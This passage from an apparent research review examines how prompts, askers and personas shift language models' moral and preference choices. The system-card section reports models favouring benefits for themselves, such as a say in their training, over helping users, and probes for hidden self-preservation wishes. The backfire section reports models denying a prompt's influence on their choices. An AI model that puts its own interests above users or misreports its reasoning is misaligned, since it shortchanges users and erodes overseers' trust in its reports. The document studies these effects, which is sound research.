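That pair of shifts was fairly symmetrical, but many were not. Suppose a model saves men and women equally often by default, a request to favour women makes it save women 80% of the time, and a request to favour men has no effect. A researcher who tried only the first request would conclude that the model is easy to influence, while one who tried only the second would conclude that it is robust. In a test with no request, the model would appear unbiased. Blandfort and colleagues looked for this asymmetry in cases where the model started out roughly even. They found significant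 asymmetry in 44% of those cases in the rescue dilemma and 39% on BBQ, or 43% and 29% after correcting for the number of tests. On DailyDilemmas the figure was only 9% before correction, partly because "even" means less when the two options stand for different values.

The strength of a model's initial bias explained at most 17% of the variation in how unevenly it responded to pushes in opposite directions, so an ordinary bias score is a poor substitute for testing both directions. The asymmetry can also be reassuring. When questions invited models to attach a bad trait to either a poor or a rich person, they picked the poor person 68% of the time, but they were much easier to push away from this stereotype than further into it.

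### When a push backfires

Changing the context sometimes moved the choice in the opposite direction from the one intended. This was true of 17.7% of the significant effects in the rescue dilemma and 10.5% on BBQ, but only 0.2% on DailyDilemmas. In one case, DeepSeek with reasoning on had to choose between saving five young people and six old people. By default it saved the six old people, but when the prompt urged it to save the old, it saved the young in six of eight trials. Eight trials are weak evidence on their own, but the percentages above are based on far more trials.

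How often pushes backfired varied greatly by model. GPT-5.2 without reasoning moved against the push in about three quarters of its significant effects, while DeepSeek rarely did. Rumours and surveys backfired most often, and worked examples and role-play least often. In rescue dilemmas where the model already had a preference, pushes against that preference backfired 26% of the time, compared with 13% for pushes in favour of it. This is a problem for correcting a bias with an instruction, because the instruction has to push against the bias.

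The models' written reasoning suggests that backfires are overcorrections. Backfires often came with remarks about fairness or discrimination, as if the request to favour one group had alerted the model to a possible wrong. Asking the model afterwards is much less informative. When Blandfort and colleagues asked, the model usually identified the sentence meant to influence it, but in 78% of the significant backfires it denied that the sentence had affected its choice. DeepSeek was an exception. In its few backfires in the rescue dilemma, it nearly always admitted that the sentence had moved its choice in the opposite direction.

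In the rescue dilemma, reasoning cut the effect of user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by an average of 65%, but on BBQ most of their effect remained. Reasoning more than tripled the effect of the worked examples on both. Models with reasoning tended to discount pleas on principle, but to treat a series of examples as evidence of a hidden rule they were supposed to find. When Grok was given examples that favoured right-handed people, it noticed the pattern and then looked for a reason why right-handedness might be valuable.

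### Moral detail, in models and in people

Sauter and Schirmer studied how much models respond to details known to sway human moral judgment. They began with dilemmas in which one action breaks a rule such as "Do not kill", and had GPT-4o write consequentialist, emotional and relational versions. After a manual check, they had 302 dilemmas and 585 variations. They tested 22 models on these with reasoning switched off, asking each question 60 times across three question formats and both orders of the options.

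In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. The added details made nearly all of them more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Consequentialist detail had the largest average effect, followed by emotional and then relational detail. How often a model broke the rule in the original dilemmas made no measurable difference to how many points it shifted.

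All three kinds of detail give the model a further reason to break the rule, so this is a one-way test by the standard of Blandfort and colleagues. It can't show whether the models would respond as strongly to a detail that favors keeping the rule, such as the hostage-taker being the model's brother. It also can't fully separate the effect of the added detail's content from the effect of a longer and more dramatic story.

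Sauter and Schirmer gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of any dilemma. People also moved towards breaking the rule, by 12 points when the added detail made the victim someone close to them (relational), 11 points when it was emotional and 8 points when it explicitly stated the benefits (consequentialist). The models' order was the reverse, with most responding most strongly to consequentialist detail.

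How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not predict whether added details would change its answers in the same way as theirs. OpenHermes 2.5, a small model, matched the human verdict on only 35% of the dilemmas, but emotional detail tended to shift its answers most on the same dilemmas where it shifted people's most, with a correlation of 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 50% of the verdicts, but the effect of relational detail on its answers was almost unrelated to the effect on people's, with a correlation of 0.09. These correlations are very uncertain because there were only 20 dilemmas. Even so, checking a model against human answers in one setting does not show a developer how it will respond in a new one.

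This appears to conflict with the results on writing jobs. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic respond less to moral detail than older ones, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models Trhlik and colleagues tested. The studies had no Claude version in common and changed different things. A model may well learn to keep following a rule when a story becomes more harrowing, and still rank outcomes differently in a Reddit post.

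### General principles and particular cases

If context changes a model's choices, its answer to a general question may not reliably predict what it does in a particular case. To test this, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions for *Alignment Revisited*, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, along with concrete scenarios in which the model had to choose whether to follow the same principle. They estimated the probability that the model endorsed the principle, using ten paraphrases of the general question, and the probability that it followed the principle in the scenarios. The average absolute difference between the two probabilities was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on most of the general questions, though it did choose in the scenarios.

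Several of the comparisons behind the 0.37 gap are not evidence of serious inconsistency. GPT-4.1 agreed that one life may be sacrificed for five and swerved a car into one pedestrian to spare five, but refused to swerve into two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a departure from the stated principle, but the model had never endorsed trading two lives for five. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. An answer about how people behave doesn't commit the model to any choice of its own.

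Some scenarios also change who the model plays. As "Peter", GPT-4.1 chose the very attractive partner over the one with the higher income. As "Kate", who had the same looks and salary as Peter, it chose the partner with the higher income. This resembles a persona prompt more than a context framing, and the result may reflect the model's beliefs about men and women rather than its own preferences. Its explanation is more telling, because it said that Kate would want somebody compatible and did not mention gender, although only gender had changed.

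A cleaner example kept Peter and the two partners and added only a list of other men's choices, most of which differed from Peter's earlier choice. GPT-4.1 switched to the majority's choice, even though its answer to the general question had been that people follow their own inclinations more than social norms.

### When the asker changes

Anthropic has tested whether its own models' choices depend on who asks, as part of assessing the models' possible welfare. The most detailed comparison is in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's reports on new models. The researchers offered the model a choice between having Anthropic carry out a measure for the model's own benefit, such as giving it a say in its training, and doing something useful, such as saving a user several hours of work.

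The question had four versions. The neutral version asked which situation the model preferred. The second said the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and the third asked about preferences for future Claude models. The fourth added a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. With no mention of the team, Mythos Preview chose its own benefit over a small amount of help 59% of the time. Mentioning the team raised this to 83%, and adding the note raised it to 91%. The card gives the last two figures in both orders, but the results for other models support this one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 47%, 80% and 90%.

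Naming the team shifted Mythos Preview's choices by about 1.2 in log-odds. Rewording had much less effect. When Anthropic asked the same question 30 times with different wordings and orders, the model departed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. The ranking of the models also stayed the same in every version, which suggests that such tests are better for comparing models than for measuring the strength of any one model's preferences.

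Changing who asks can also reorder a model's preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a similar set of choices and ranks the measures by how often the model picked them over being more helpful. Having a say in its own training came first, and having a say in the deployment of its successor came second. When the prompt no longer mentioned Anthropic, they fell to ninth and twelfth. Being consulted about red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, rose nine places, but only because the model's interest in it fell less than its interest in other measures.

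Anthropic ran this comparison because a model might hide some wishes from the company that trains it, especially a wish for self-preservation. Continued deployment ranked low whether or not the prompt mentioned Anthropic, so there is little sign that the model was hiding such a wish.

Later cards do not resolve this question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the same kind of trade-off but doesn't compare prompts that mention the company with prompts that don't. Its results also aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the researchers changed the prompt. They changed it because Opus 5 reasoned that it would refuse to harm users anyway and could take the benefit with no downside.

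In a different test in the Opus 5 card, automated interviewers asked the model how it felt about its situation, some leading it towards positive answers and others towards negative ones. Its ratings differed by an average of 0.58 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.57 for Opus 4.8. Leading questions therefore had little effect on Opus 5's ratings, although its ranking had changed a lot when the prompt didn't mention Anthropic.

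### A new preference or a guess about the asker

These shifts have two obvious explanations. The context may change what the model prefers, for example by making it rely more on values it learned from news articles or Reddit. Or the model's preference may stay the same while its prediction of what the asker wants to hear changes. Trhlik and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between the two with their experiments.

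The second explanation fits many of the findings. A sentence about the user's wishes should have little effect on a choice between strangers' lives unless the model cares what the user wants. Reasoning models explicitly treated worked examples as clues to what the task required. A model could easily read a question from a welfare team as an invitation to ask for something.

But a simple desire to please cannot explain everything. GPT-5.2 often moved against a push, which a model that only wanted to please would not do unless it had concluded that the push was a test of its fairness. Results on ordinary tasks are also hard to explain this way. Anthropic had Mythos Preview choose between tasks under several instructions. When the model was asked which task seemed most enjoyable or engaging, its ranking resembled the default one, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. The correlation fell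 to 0.48 when it was asked which task was most helpful. The default choices were therefore not just the model's estimate of what would help most. A model told the choice is "entirely up to you" might still infer that the asker wants it to show some taste of its own.

The Opus 4.8 result suggests a third explanation, that the model's preferences stayed the same and its estimate of whether they would be met changed. When the prompt didn't mention Anthropic, the model wrote in its reasoning that the measures were speculative and unlikely to carry any weight. A say in training is worth very little unless the developer is the one offering it.

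The explanations overlap. If post-training has made doing what the user wants one of the model's own preferences, then a new guess about the user changes its choices in the same way that a new fact about the world would. A later comparison of the three methods covers a formal version of this idea, in which context acts as evidence. The explanations still lead to different predictions. If the model is guessing what the user wants, its choices should follow the apparent wishes of whoever is present, and a developer could make them more consistent by stating those wishes clearly. If the setting has instead led the model to act on different values, such a statement should have much less effect.

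Some experiments could separate the explanations. A researcher could vary the asker and the asker's wish independently, so that a welfare team sometimes hopes the model will choose a benefit for itself and sometimes hopes it will choose to help. If the choices change with the team's hope, the model is guessing what the asker wants, but if they depend only on the team's name, another explanation is needed. To test the third explanation, the researcher could guarantee in the prompt that the chosen measure will go ahead no matter who is asking. If that explanation is right, the drop from first place to ninth should largely disappear.

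For writing jobs, the researcher could ask the model, in a separate conversation, which option a news editor or a Reddit reader would want it to pick. If the guessing explanation is right, the model's choices should shift a lot where these expectations differ and little where they agree. The conversation has to be separate because a model's account of its own choice is unreliable, as shown when models denied the backfires and didn't mention Kate's gender. It would also help to test behaviour that the asker has no evident interest in. If a model has really come to value an outcome more while writing a Reddit post, this should affect other things it does during the same job, such as the advice it gives about donations, and not only what it picks when asked to choose A or B.

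## Telling the model to be someone

A context framing often leaves it unclear whose wishes the model should follow. A persona prompt specifies this by telling the model to choose as a particular person would. But the model may imitate only how that person talks, while its choices stay the same.

### What to put in the prompt

The simplest persona is a demographic label, such as an age, a sex or a country. Other prompts name a role, such as mathematician or safety monitor, or describe a character with a name and a history, such as the sadist Damien Kross, one of seven personas tested on Gemma-3-27B. A prompt can also describe a set of values without naming an identity. *More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two such prompts, one telling the model to decide by "objective logic and consistency" and the other by "empathy and personal values".

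Values in a persona prompt seem to affect a model's choices more than biographical details do. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied 57 attributes one at a time, and the largest effects came mostly from values and attitudes. This is unsurprising because "A core value that guides your choices is fairness" is almost an instruction about what to pick, while an age is only a hint. But researchers also learn less from such a prompt, since a model told that it loves mathematics may only be following an instruction when it picks the mathematics problem. They learn more from choices about things the prompt didn't mention.

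A trait can have less effect when it is part of a long description. Zhou and colleagues inserted single traits into full synthetic profiles, the longest of which made a prompt of nearly 4,000 tokens. In base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, an inserted trait kept only 2–10% of the effect it had on its own. In three post-trained Qwen models, it kept roughly 9–13%. The trait may have mattered less because the model already had a detailed picture of the person, or because the model failed to pick it out of a long prompt. The experiment does not show which. A full profile may still represent the whole person better than a label does.

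The persona can go in the system prompt or in the user's message. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) compared the two in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. For Llama, which they class as heavily optimised for system prompts, putting the persona in the system prompt brought larger benefits and less damage. For Qwen and Mixtral, the position made little difference.

### Better tone, worse recall

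Hu and colleagues mainly studied which tasks a persona helps with. They generated twelve personas, each at three lengths, and tested them on six models. Eight of the personas were experts in fields such as coding or the humanities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. On MT-Bench, where a judge model marks open-ended answers out of ten, the long personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered coding scores by 0.65.

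In one example from Hu and colleagues, Mistral-7B had to find the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36. With a mathematics expert persona, it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3, when there is only one. The researchers suggest that a persona brings out the structure and tone rewarded in post-training but adds no knowledge, and that following the persona interferes with recall.

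Even the gains in tone and format from expert prompts are not dependable. These prompts lowered Mistral-7B's average MT-Bench score from 8.74 to 7.16. On Llama-3.1-8B, they cut MMLU accuracy from 68.4% to 46.3% overall, and to 21.8% on the social science questions. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so part of that loss probably comes from answers the scoring program could not read.

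The safety monitor persona changed what models agreed to do, which is closer to a preference. Its long version raised the refusal rate on a set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) from 53.2% to 70.9%, a log-odds shift of about 0.76. The shortest version added only 8.9 percentage points, so length helped here, although it hurt recall.

Damage to recall also matters in a preference test. If a persona makes a model worse at arithmetic, the model may choose a different lottery because it has miscalculated the payoffs. Asking the model questions with known answers, both with and without the persona, would help detect this.

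### Predictable but not portable

Zhou and colleagues tested how far a persona's effect on one set of questions can predict its effect on others. They asked each A-or-B question twice, changing one attribute of the persona, for instance from a lower to a higher tolerance for risk, and measured the effect as the shift in log-odds. The questions covered three domains: opinions, decisions such as whether to join a neighbourhood clean-up or visit an exhibition, and judgments of other people's behaviour. The researchers used 181 questions to fit their predictions and 45 new ones to test them.

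They worked with seven pairs of small open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. A pair consisted of two checkpoints, or saved versions, of one model, before and after post-training. The simplest prediction is that post-training multiplies every persona effect by the same number:

ŷ = *g* · *x*

where *x* is an effect in the base checkpoint, ŷ is the predicted effect after post-training, and *g* is the multiplier, which Zhou and colleagues call a gain. A richer version gives each combination of attribute and domain its own gain, 171 in all. To score a prediction, they computed

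Q² = 1 − Σ(*y* − ŷ)² / Σ*y*²

where *y* is the effect they actually observed, with weights that balance the attributes and domains. A score of 1 is perfect, and predicting that personas have no effect scores 0.

On new questions, the single gain achieved a Q² between 0.62 and 0.79. Using separate gains raised Q² by 0.031 in OLMo-3 and 0.013 in Qwen2.5, but the other five pairs showed no significant improvement under the strictest test. Even in OLMo-3, the typical error fell only from 1.054 to 1.010 in log-odds, though this small improvement reflects a real pattern. The first stage of OLMo-3's post-training strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations but weakened the effect of gender in all three domains.

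The researchers then used the gains from one pair to predict another, in 42 combinations. With one adjustable number for overall strength, these borrowed gains did worse than a single gain in 40 of the 42, and significantly worse in 29. In OLMo-3, the model's own gains had added 3.1 points, but borrowed gains subtracted 1.8 on average. Adding a second adjustable number removed the significant losses, but the median benefit was only 0.03 points.

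Zhou and colleagues ran a simpler test that is closer to what most users would try, because it needs no base checkpoint. They took the persona effects measured in one post-trained model, rescaled them once, and used them to predict another model's effects on the same questions. The median score was 0.47.

An effect can be predictable within one model and still not carry over to another. For example, post-training could multiply the effect of age by 1.1 and the effect of religion by 0.9 in one model, but by 0.9 and 1.1 in another. Each pair of multipliers would predict the effects on new questions well for its own model. The two pairs would have a correlation of 0.98 if one did not first subtract the average, because all four numbers are close to 1. But using the first model's multipliers for the second, even after the best rescaling, would produce about four times the squared error of multiplying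 both effects by 1.

The same thing happened when the researchers kept the model and changed the prompt. The gains under the old and new prompts correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, but at only 0.15 to 0.63 once the shared average was removed. One new wording described the persona in the third person and asked for "the respondent's selection" instead of addressing the model as the persona. For five of six post-trained models, the effects measured under the old wording predicted the new ones with scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. For Qwen3 the score was 0.28, but a single rescaling raised it to 0.81, so the rewording had mostly changed how strongly that model responded. Fitting new gains for each attribute and domain improved the predictions further in all six models, significantly in four.

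Some changes did less harm. When only the worked examples in the prompt changed, the old pattern remained useful in four of six models. In a separate test with 16 attributes, it carried over between five country settings in all five models tested. But a new model or a reworded persona still calls for new measurements. With 64 questions per attribute, updated gains beat borrowed ones in every setting tested, though updating them took about 36,700 prompts per checkpoint pair. All of these results come from small models and single-letter answers, so the numbers may differ for larger models.

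### Responsiveness is not accuracy

If a persona is meant to represent real people, a large effect on the model's answers is useful only if real people's answers differ in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues compared models with answers from American opinion surveys. In six of eight comparisons, the checkpoint whose answers changed most with the persona was the one that matched people worse. In Qwen2.5, choosing that checkpoint raised prediction error by up to 1.41 nats, compared with a total error of 0.69 nats for answering 50–50 to everything.

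The more responsive checkpoint was always the post-trained one, so the comparison cannot show that responsiveness itself causes a poor fit. Most of the problem was overconfidence. For example, a model may give an answer a 99% probability when 60% of the group chose it. Softening each checkpoint's probabilities by one number fitted to human answers reduced the extra loss from choosing the worse-fitting checkpoint to at most 0.005 nats.

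However, softening cannot correct the order of the groups. If a model portrays regular churchgoers as more likely to agree with a statement when they are actually less likely to, it remains wrong at any level of confidence. On 141 differences between real groups, post-trained models got the direction right 57–70% of the time. When the human respondents were split in half, the direction in one half matched the direction in the other 95% of the time. Base models did about as poorly as post-trained ones, so post-training did not create this problem.

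Adding a persona can also reduce accuracy, as *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) shows for social customs. The study used situations in which a personal preference conflicts with a local norm, such as a guest at a Finnish home who would rather not enter the sauna naked. In each situation, people were asked what they would do and what others would consider appropriate. The 200 participants came from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Models answered the same questions, either without a persona or with one that matched a participant's country, age and gender.

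The persona brought OLMo's and Qwen's answers closer to the share of people who followed the norm, cutting the average gap from 0.28 to 0.22 for OLMo and from 0.19 to 0.15 for Qwen. It widened the gap from 0.09 to 0.13 for DeepSeek and from 0.16 to 0.17 for Mistral. OLMo and Qwen started with the largest gaps, so a persona may help more when a model's default answers are far off. The paper prints identical persona results for the other two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama, which is probably an error.

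Indian and American personas improved the match slightly, Brazilian ones made almost no difference, and British and South African ones made it worse. These averages include the two doubtful models, so they are only a rough guide. The presentation of the question also had a large effect. When Borah and colleagues cut the prompt to its essentials, agreement with people rose by 11.7 percentage points, largely because the models followed norms more often.

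### A trained-in personality against an opposing prompt

A persona prompt has to work against whatever tendencies training has left in the model. Liu and colleagues studied this by training a tendency into four small models, then prompting for its opposite. They used the contrast between "Thinking" and "Feeling" from the Myers–Briggs personality questionnaire. They trained one version of each model to prefer Thinking answers and another to prefer Feeling answers, using about 12,000 pairs of opposing responses.

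On the questionnaire, the prompt largely overrode the model's default preference. The Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B chose 83% Feeling answers by default but only 11% with a Thinking prompt, almost the same as the original model's 9% with that prompt.

The two models still differed in their choices when given a Thinking prompt. In one task, the model had seen one payout from one machine and three from another, and had to pick a machine. The original model picked the less familiar machine 74% of the time and the Feeling version 31%. With the Thinking prompt, the figures were 79% and 66%. In log-odds, about a third of the original gap remained, whereas the gap on the questionnaire had almost disappeared.

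Liu and colleagues report that the trained tendency kept its direction in 73.9% of 138 such comparisons. They count a case as "retained" even when there was no shift, often because the model gave a particular answer either 0% or 100% of the time. Excluding the roughly two dozen comparisons without a shift lowers the share to about 68%.

The measure also compares the trained and prompted model with the original model without a prompt. In a task about risky lotteries, the original Llama 3.2 3B chose the riskier lottery 54% of the time and the Thinking version 51%. With a Feeling prompt, both chose it 23% of the time. The case counts as retained because 51% and 23% are both below 54%, even though the training no longer made any difference. Conversely, some cases counted as "reversed" even though the trained model still differed from the original under the same prompt. The machine task is better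 evidence because it compares models given the same prompt.

### A changed choice or a changed voice

A model can sound like a cautious accountant and still pick the same tasks as the default persona. Grading how well its prose fits the character will not reveal this. The questionnaire answers in the Liu study have a similar weakness, because the model is describing a personality, and that description is easier to change on request than a decision about which machine to play.

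One remedy is to keep the persona's voice out of the answer. The prompts in that study included instructions to apply the personality "silently" and to keep to the required answer format. The researcher can then compare the letters chosen with and without the persona, with the options in both orders, as for any other intervention. It is better still to have the model carry out the task it picks, because then it can't just name the option that suits the character.

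A changed letter may still have nothing to do with the persona's values. In the lottery task, the Thinking and Feeling prompts both reduced Llama 3.2 3B's risky choices from 54% to 23%. Since the two personalities are opposites, the likely cause is something the prompts share, such as the mere presence of a personality instruction.

Like any other intervention, a persona needs its opposite as a control, and preferably also an unrelated persona of similar length. Hu and colleagues found that, in models trained on another model's written reasoning, a mismatched expert persona raised coding and science scores about as much as a matching one.

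### Signs of failure

A caricature reduces the person to the label. The answers may move in a plausible direction but too far, as with the overconfident survey answers, or everyone who shares the label may give the same reply. Borah and colleagues had each model answer every item as 20 different personas. On average, 91% of the personas agreed about what they would personally do and 96% about what was appropriate. The models' disagreement was also a poor guide to which situations divide people, correlating with human disagreement at 0.24 at best. Comparing the spread of answers with that of a real group reveals this failure, while comparing only the majority answers can hide it.

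A forced choice can hide a model's refusal to play a part, which is obvious when the model refuses in words. Researchers often compare only the probabilities of the letters A and B, ignoring anything else the model might have written. In one check on the post-trained Qwen2.5, Zhou and colleagues found that the two letters together had as little as 0.2% of the probability. When that share is so small, the log-odds between the letters are a poor guide to what the model would do if it could answer freely. Collecting some free-text answers helps show whether this is happening.

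Drift back to the default persona is easiest to notice when the model starts calling itself an AI or adding the assistant's usual caveats, but the model's choices can also drift while it still sounds in character. Short tests miss this drift, and so do tests that repeat the persona at every turn, as Liu and colleagues did in their interactive tasks. A researcher can check for it by giving the persona once, asking a set of pairwise choices immediately, and asking them again after a long conversation. If the later utility scores have moved towards those of the default persona, the prompt is influencing the choices less than it did at the start.

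## Why persona prompts may have less effect on newer models

A persona prompt may barely change a model's choices because the model is newer. Developers train newer models more heavily, which may leave them less able or less inclined to choose as someone else would. Newer models are also often larger and have usually had more post-training, part of which may have taught them to reason at length before answering. Each of these differences could weaken the effect of a persona prompt, and some could strengthen it.

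Controlled experiments have isolated only the effect of post-training. In these experiments, researchers trained a model further and measured how well it still adopted a view on request. Some studies compare models of different sizes within one family, but they measure accuracy rather than preferences. No published study seems to run the same test of persona-prompted preferences on successive generations of one model family, so any claim about the effect of a model's release date relies on indirect comparisons.

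### Training a model towards one side

The most direct evidence comes from Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer's *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026). They trained models to favour one side of a disagreement and then asked them to take the other. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values. In one question, a traveller can either settle the details beforehand or keep the plans flexible, a choice that depends on how comfortable someone is with uncertainty. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, including individual choice versus duty to a group, and deference to authority versus equal voice.

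For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side and saved checkpoints during training. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to imitate the favoured answers. They also trained Llama with rewards, and GPT-4.1 mini with a related method that learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They kept a third of the questions out of training, along with every question about work or family, to see whether the effects spread to new topics.

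At each checkpoint, they asked the held-out questions with no further instruction to get the model's default answers. They then asked them again with one side described as a principle to follow, even where the model would otherwise recommend something else. A question counted as steerable only if the model gave the requested answer for both sides. These instructions give the model values without an identity, so they are not quite persona prompts, but values and attitudes tend to be the part of a persona with the largest effect.

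The defaults changed very quickly. With imitation training, the models chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions after a small part of the first pass through the data. Steerability started high and fell as training continued. In the other two kinds of training, it fell further when the researchers loosened the penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. Steerability also fell on work and family questions. When steering failed, the model gave the trained side's answer whichever side the prompt asked for.

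The models remained steerable until later in training when they answered in their own words. Some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it, although further training weakened this ability too. A persona may therefore still sound convincing after it has lost much of its influence on the model's choices.

This experiment shows that post-training can reduce steerability when nothing else about the model changes. However, the training was deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues do not claim that it represents the training of deployed models, which combines many aims. They also ran each configuration only once, so they cannot say how much the results would vary between runs.

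### "Can't" or "won't"

A model may fail to express a requested view because it can't identify which answer fits that view, or because it can identify the answer but doesn't give it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To separate them, they reused the description of one side and the two answers, but asked the model which answer expressed that side. If the model identified the right answer for both sides and still didn't follow the instruction, they counted a "won't" failure. If it failed at both tasks, they counted a "can't" failure.

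Recognition fell at nearly the same rate as steerability, and in most cases where steering failed, recognition failed too. Only a small share of the steering failures looked like refusals.

The researchers then tried to repair recognition directly. They trained the final Llama checkpoints, which scored near zero on both measures, to answer recognition questions correctly for both sides. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability both rose above 90% on held-out questions, while the models largely kept their trained defaults. Dierking and colleagues caution that the two kinds of prompt are worded alike, so the models may only have transferred a skill between very similar tasks. They tested the repair only on Llama.

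The word "can't" may also overstate what the models had lost. A model got credit for recognition only if it was right about both sides, so random guessing would score about 25%. The simplest explanation for a score near zero is that the model picked the same answer under both descriptions. That suggests it was giving the trained answer whatever the question, rather than that it had lost the ability to identify the individualist answer. The quick recovery fits this explanation, as does some checkpoints' remaining ability to argue for the other side.

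The answer format is another reason for caution. The researchers trained the open-weight models on whole answer sentences but tested them by comparing the probabilities of the letters A and B. After reward training, the two letters together had less than 40% of the probability in most configurations. Reward training may therefore have caused part of the measured loss of steerability by disrupting how the models answer multiple-choice questions. This can't explain the whole loss, because steerability in free text eventually fell as well.

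### What reward training does to the odds

There is also a mathematical reason to expect reward training to entrench a favoured view. This kind of training looks for answer probabilities π that maximise

expected reward − (1/β) · KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ stands for the starting model's probabilities and KL measures how far π has moved from them. The number β sets the pressure. When it is large, moving away from the starting model costs little.

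At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The marginal value of each answer *y*, which is r(*y*) − (1/β)(ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + 1), must therefore be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) · exp(β · r(*y*)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing this formula for answer *a* by the same formula for answer *b* removes Z:

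π(*a*) / π(*b*) = (π₀(*a*) / π₀(*b*)) · exp(β · (r(*a*) − r(*b*)))

Training can turn a slight preference in the reward into near certainty. If every answer expressing the favoured view earns at least Δ more reward than every answer expressing the other view, training multiplies the odds of each favoured answer against each disfavoured one, and so the overall odds between the two views, by at least exp(βΔ). For example, with a reward gap of 0.3 and β at 10, the factor is exp(3), or about 20, which turns an even split into 95 to 5. Doubling β raises the favoured view's share to 99.8%.

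Applying this to persona prompts requires a further assumption. The formula holds for one prompt at a time, and adding a persona creates a different prompt, with its own starting probabilities and possibly its own rewards. If the reward favours answers that fit the persona, training should make the persona more effective. If the training data contain no persona prompts, the formula doesn't predict how training changes their effect, which depends on how the model generalises.

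If the reward gap is the same with and without the persona, the formula predicts that training adds the same amount to the log-odds in both cases. The persona then shifts the log-odds as much as before, but this may no longer be enough to change the model's choice. Suppose the starting model is evenly split between two answers, and a persona lowers the log-odds of the answer that training favours by 3, taking its probability from 50% to 5%. If training adds 6 to the log-odds, the probability becomes 99.8% without the persona and 95% with it. The persona's effect has shrunk from 45 percentage points to less than 5, although it still lowers the log-odds by 3. Dierking and colleagues counted which answer was more probable, so their main measure cannot distinguish a smaller log-odds shift from a stronger default preference.

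Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep one view from crowding out the other. The developer sets a target share for each view, and training penalises the model when its answers stray from that share. In theory, a view with a positive target keeps some probability no matter how large β becomes. In two preliminary tests, the method brought the mix of views closer to the target while the model still learned what the reward favoured on a different dimension. However, the method acts on the default, and the researchers leave open whether it also preserves steerability.

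### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

Released models show a milder version of the same loss. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman et al., 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each task gave the model a description and some examples, such as one person's answers to earlier survey questions, and the model had to predict the next answer. To do well, it had to adapt to the examples instead of relying on its default predictions.

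Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Nearly all the rest showed no significant change. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training optimises. Instruction tuning rarely hurt performance on ordinary tests of ability, such as those with one correct answer, so the models had not lost the general ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

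Accuracy often fell only slightly. On individual answers to the World Values Survey, it dropped from 42.1% to 40.4% for Gemma, from 41.1% to 40.6% for Qwen and from 41.6% to 39.4% for Llama. A measure that penalises confident mistakes worsened much more, rising from 1.50 to 4.10 for Gemma.

A model's answers can change a great deal when it reads a description of a person and still fit that person badly. Steerability could then appear to have risen if it is measured by the size of the change, but to have fallen if it is measured by the fit.

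Instruction tuning includes many kinds of training, and the comparison cannot identify which of them causes the damage. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may give models strong priors that examples cannot easily override, or that developers may optimise too much for tasks with a single correct answer. They also trained base models directly on the kind of task used in the comparison. On held-out multiple-choice tasks, the trained models matched the base models' accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, exceeded it in 3 and fell short in 2. These models skipped the usual chat training, so the result doesn't show that a full assistant could keep the same flexibility.

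### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a more recent part of post-training and a common way to train models to reason. The model works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and gets a reward when its final answer is correct, regardless of the solution's wording or tone.

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, argue that such training nevertheless filters styles. They treat a response as if the model first picked a style and then reasoned in it. Suppose that reasoning in a certain style leads to a correct answer with probability μ. By the formula above, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, training multiplies the weight of that style by a factor proportional to

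1 + (exp(β) − 1) · μ

When β is 2, a style that gives correct answers 90% of the time gains about four times as much weight as one that does so 10% of the time. (Oh and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity.) If a model solves fewer problems when it talks like a kindergartener, it will learn to talk that way less, even though nobody penalised that style.

The argument assumes that a persona affects the reasoning only through style. This simplification is convenient for mathematics, but it ignores that a persona prompt in a preference test is supposed to change what the model concludes. A choice between writing a story and solving a physics problem also has no correct answer for a program to check, so any effect on preferences would have to be a side effect.

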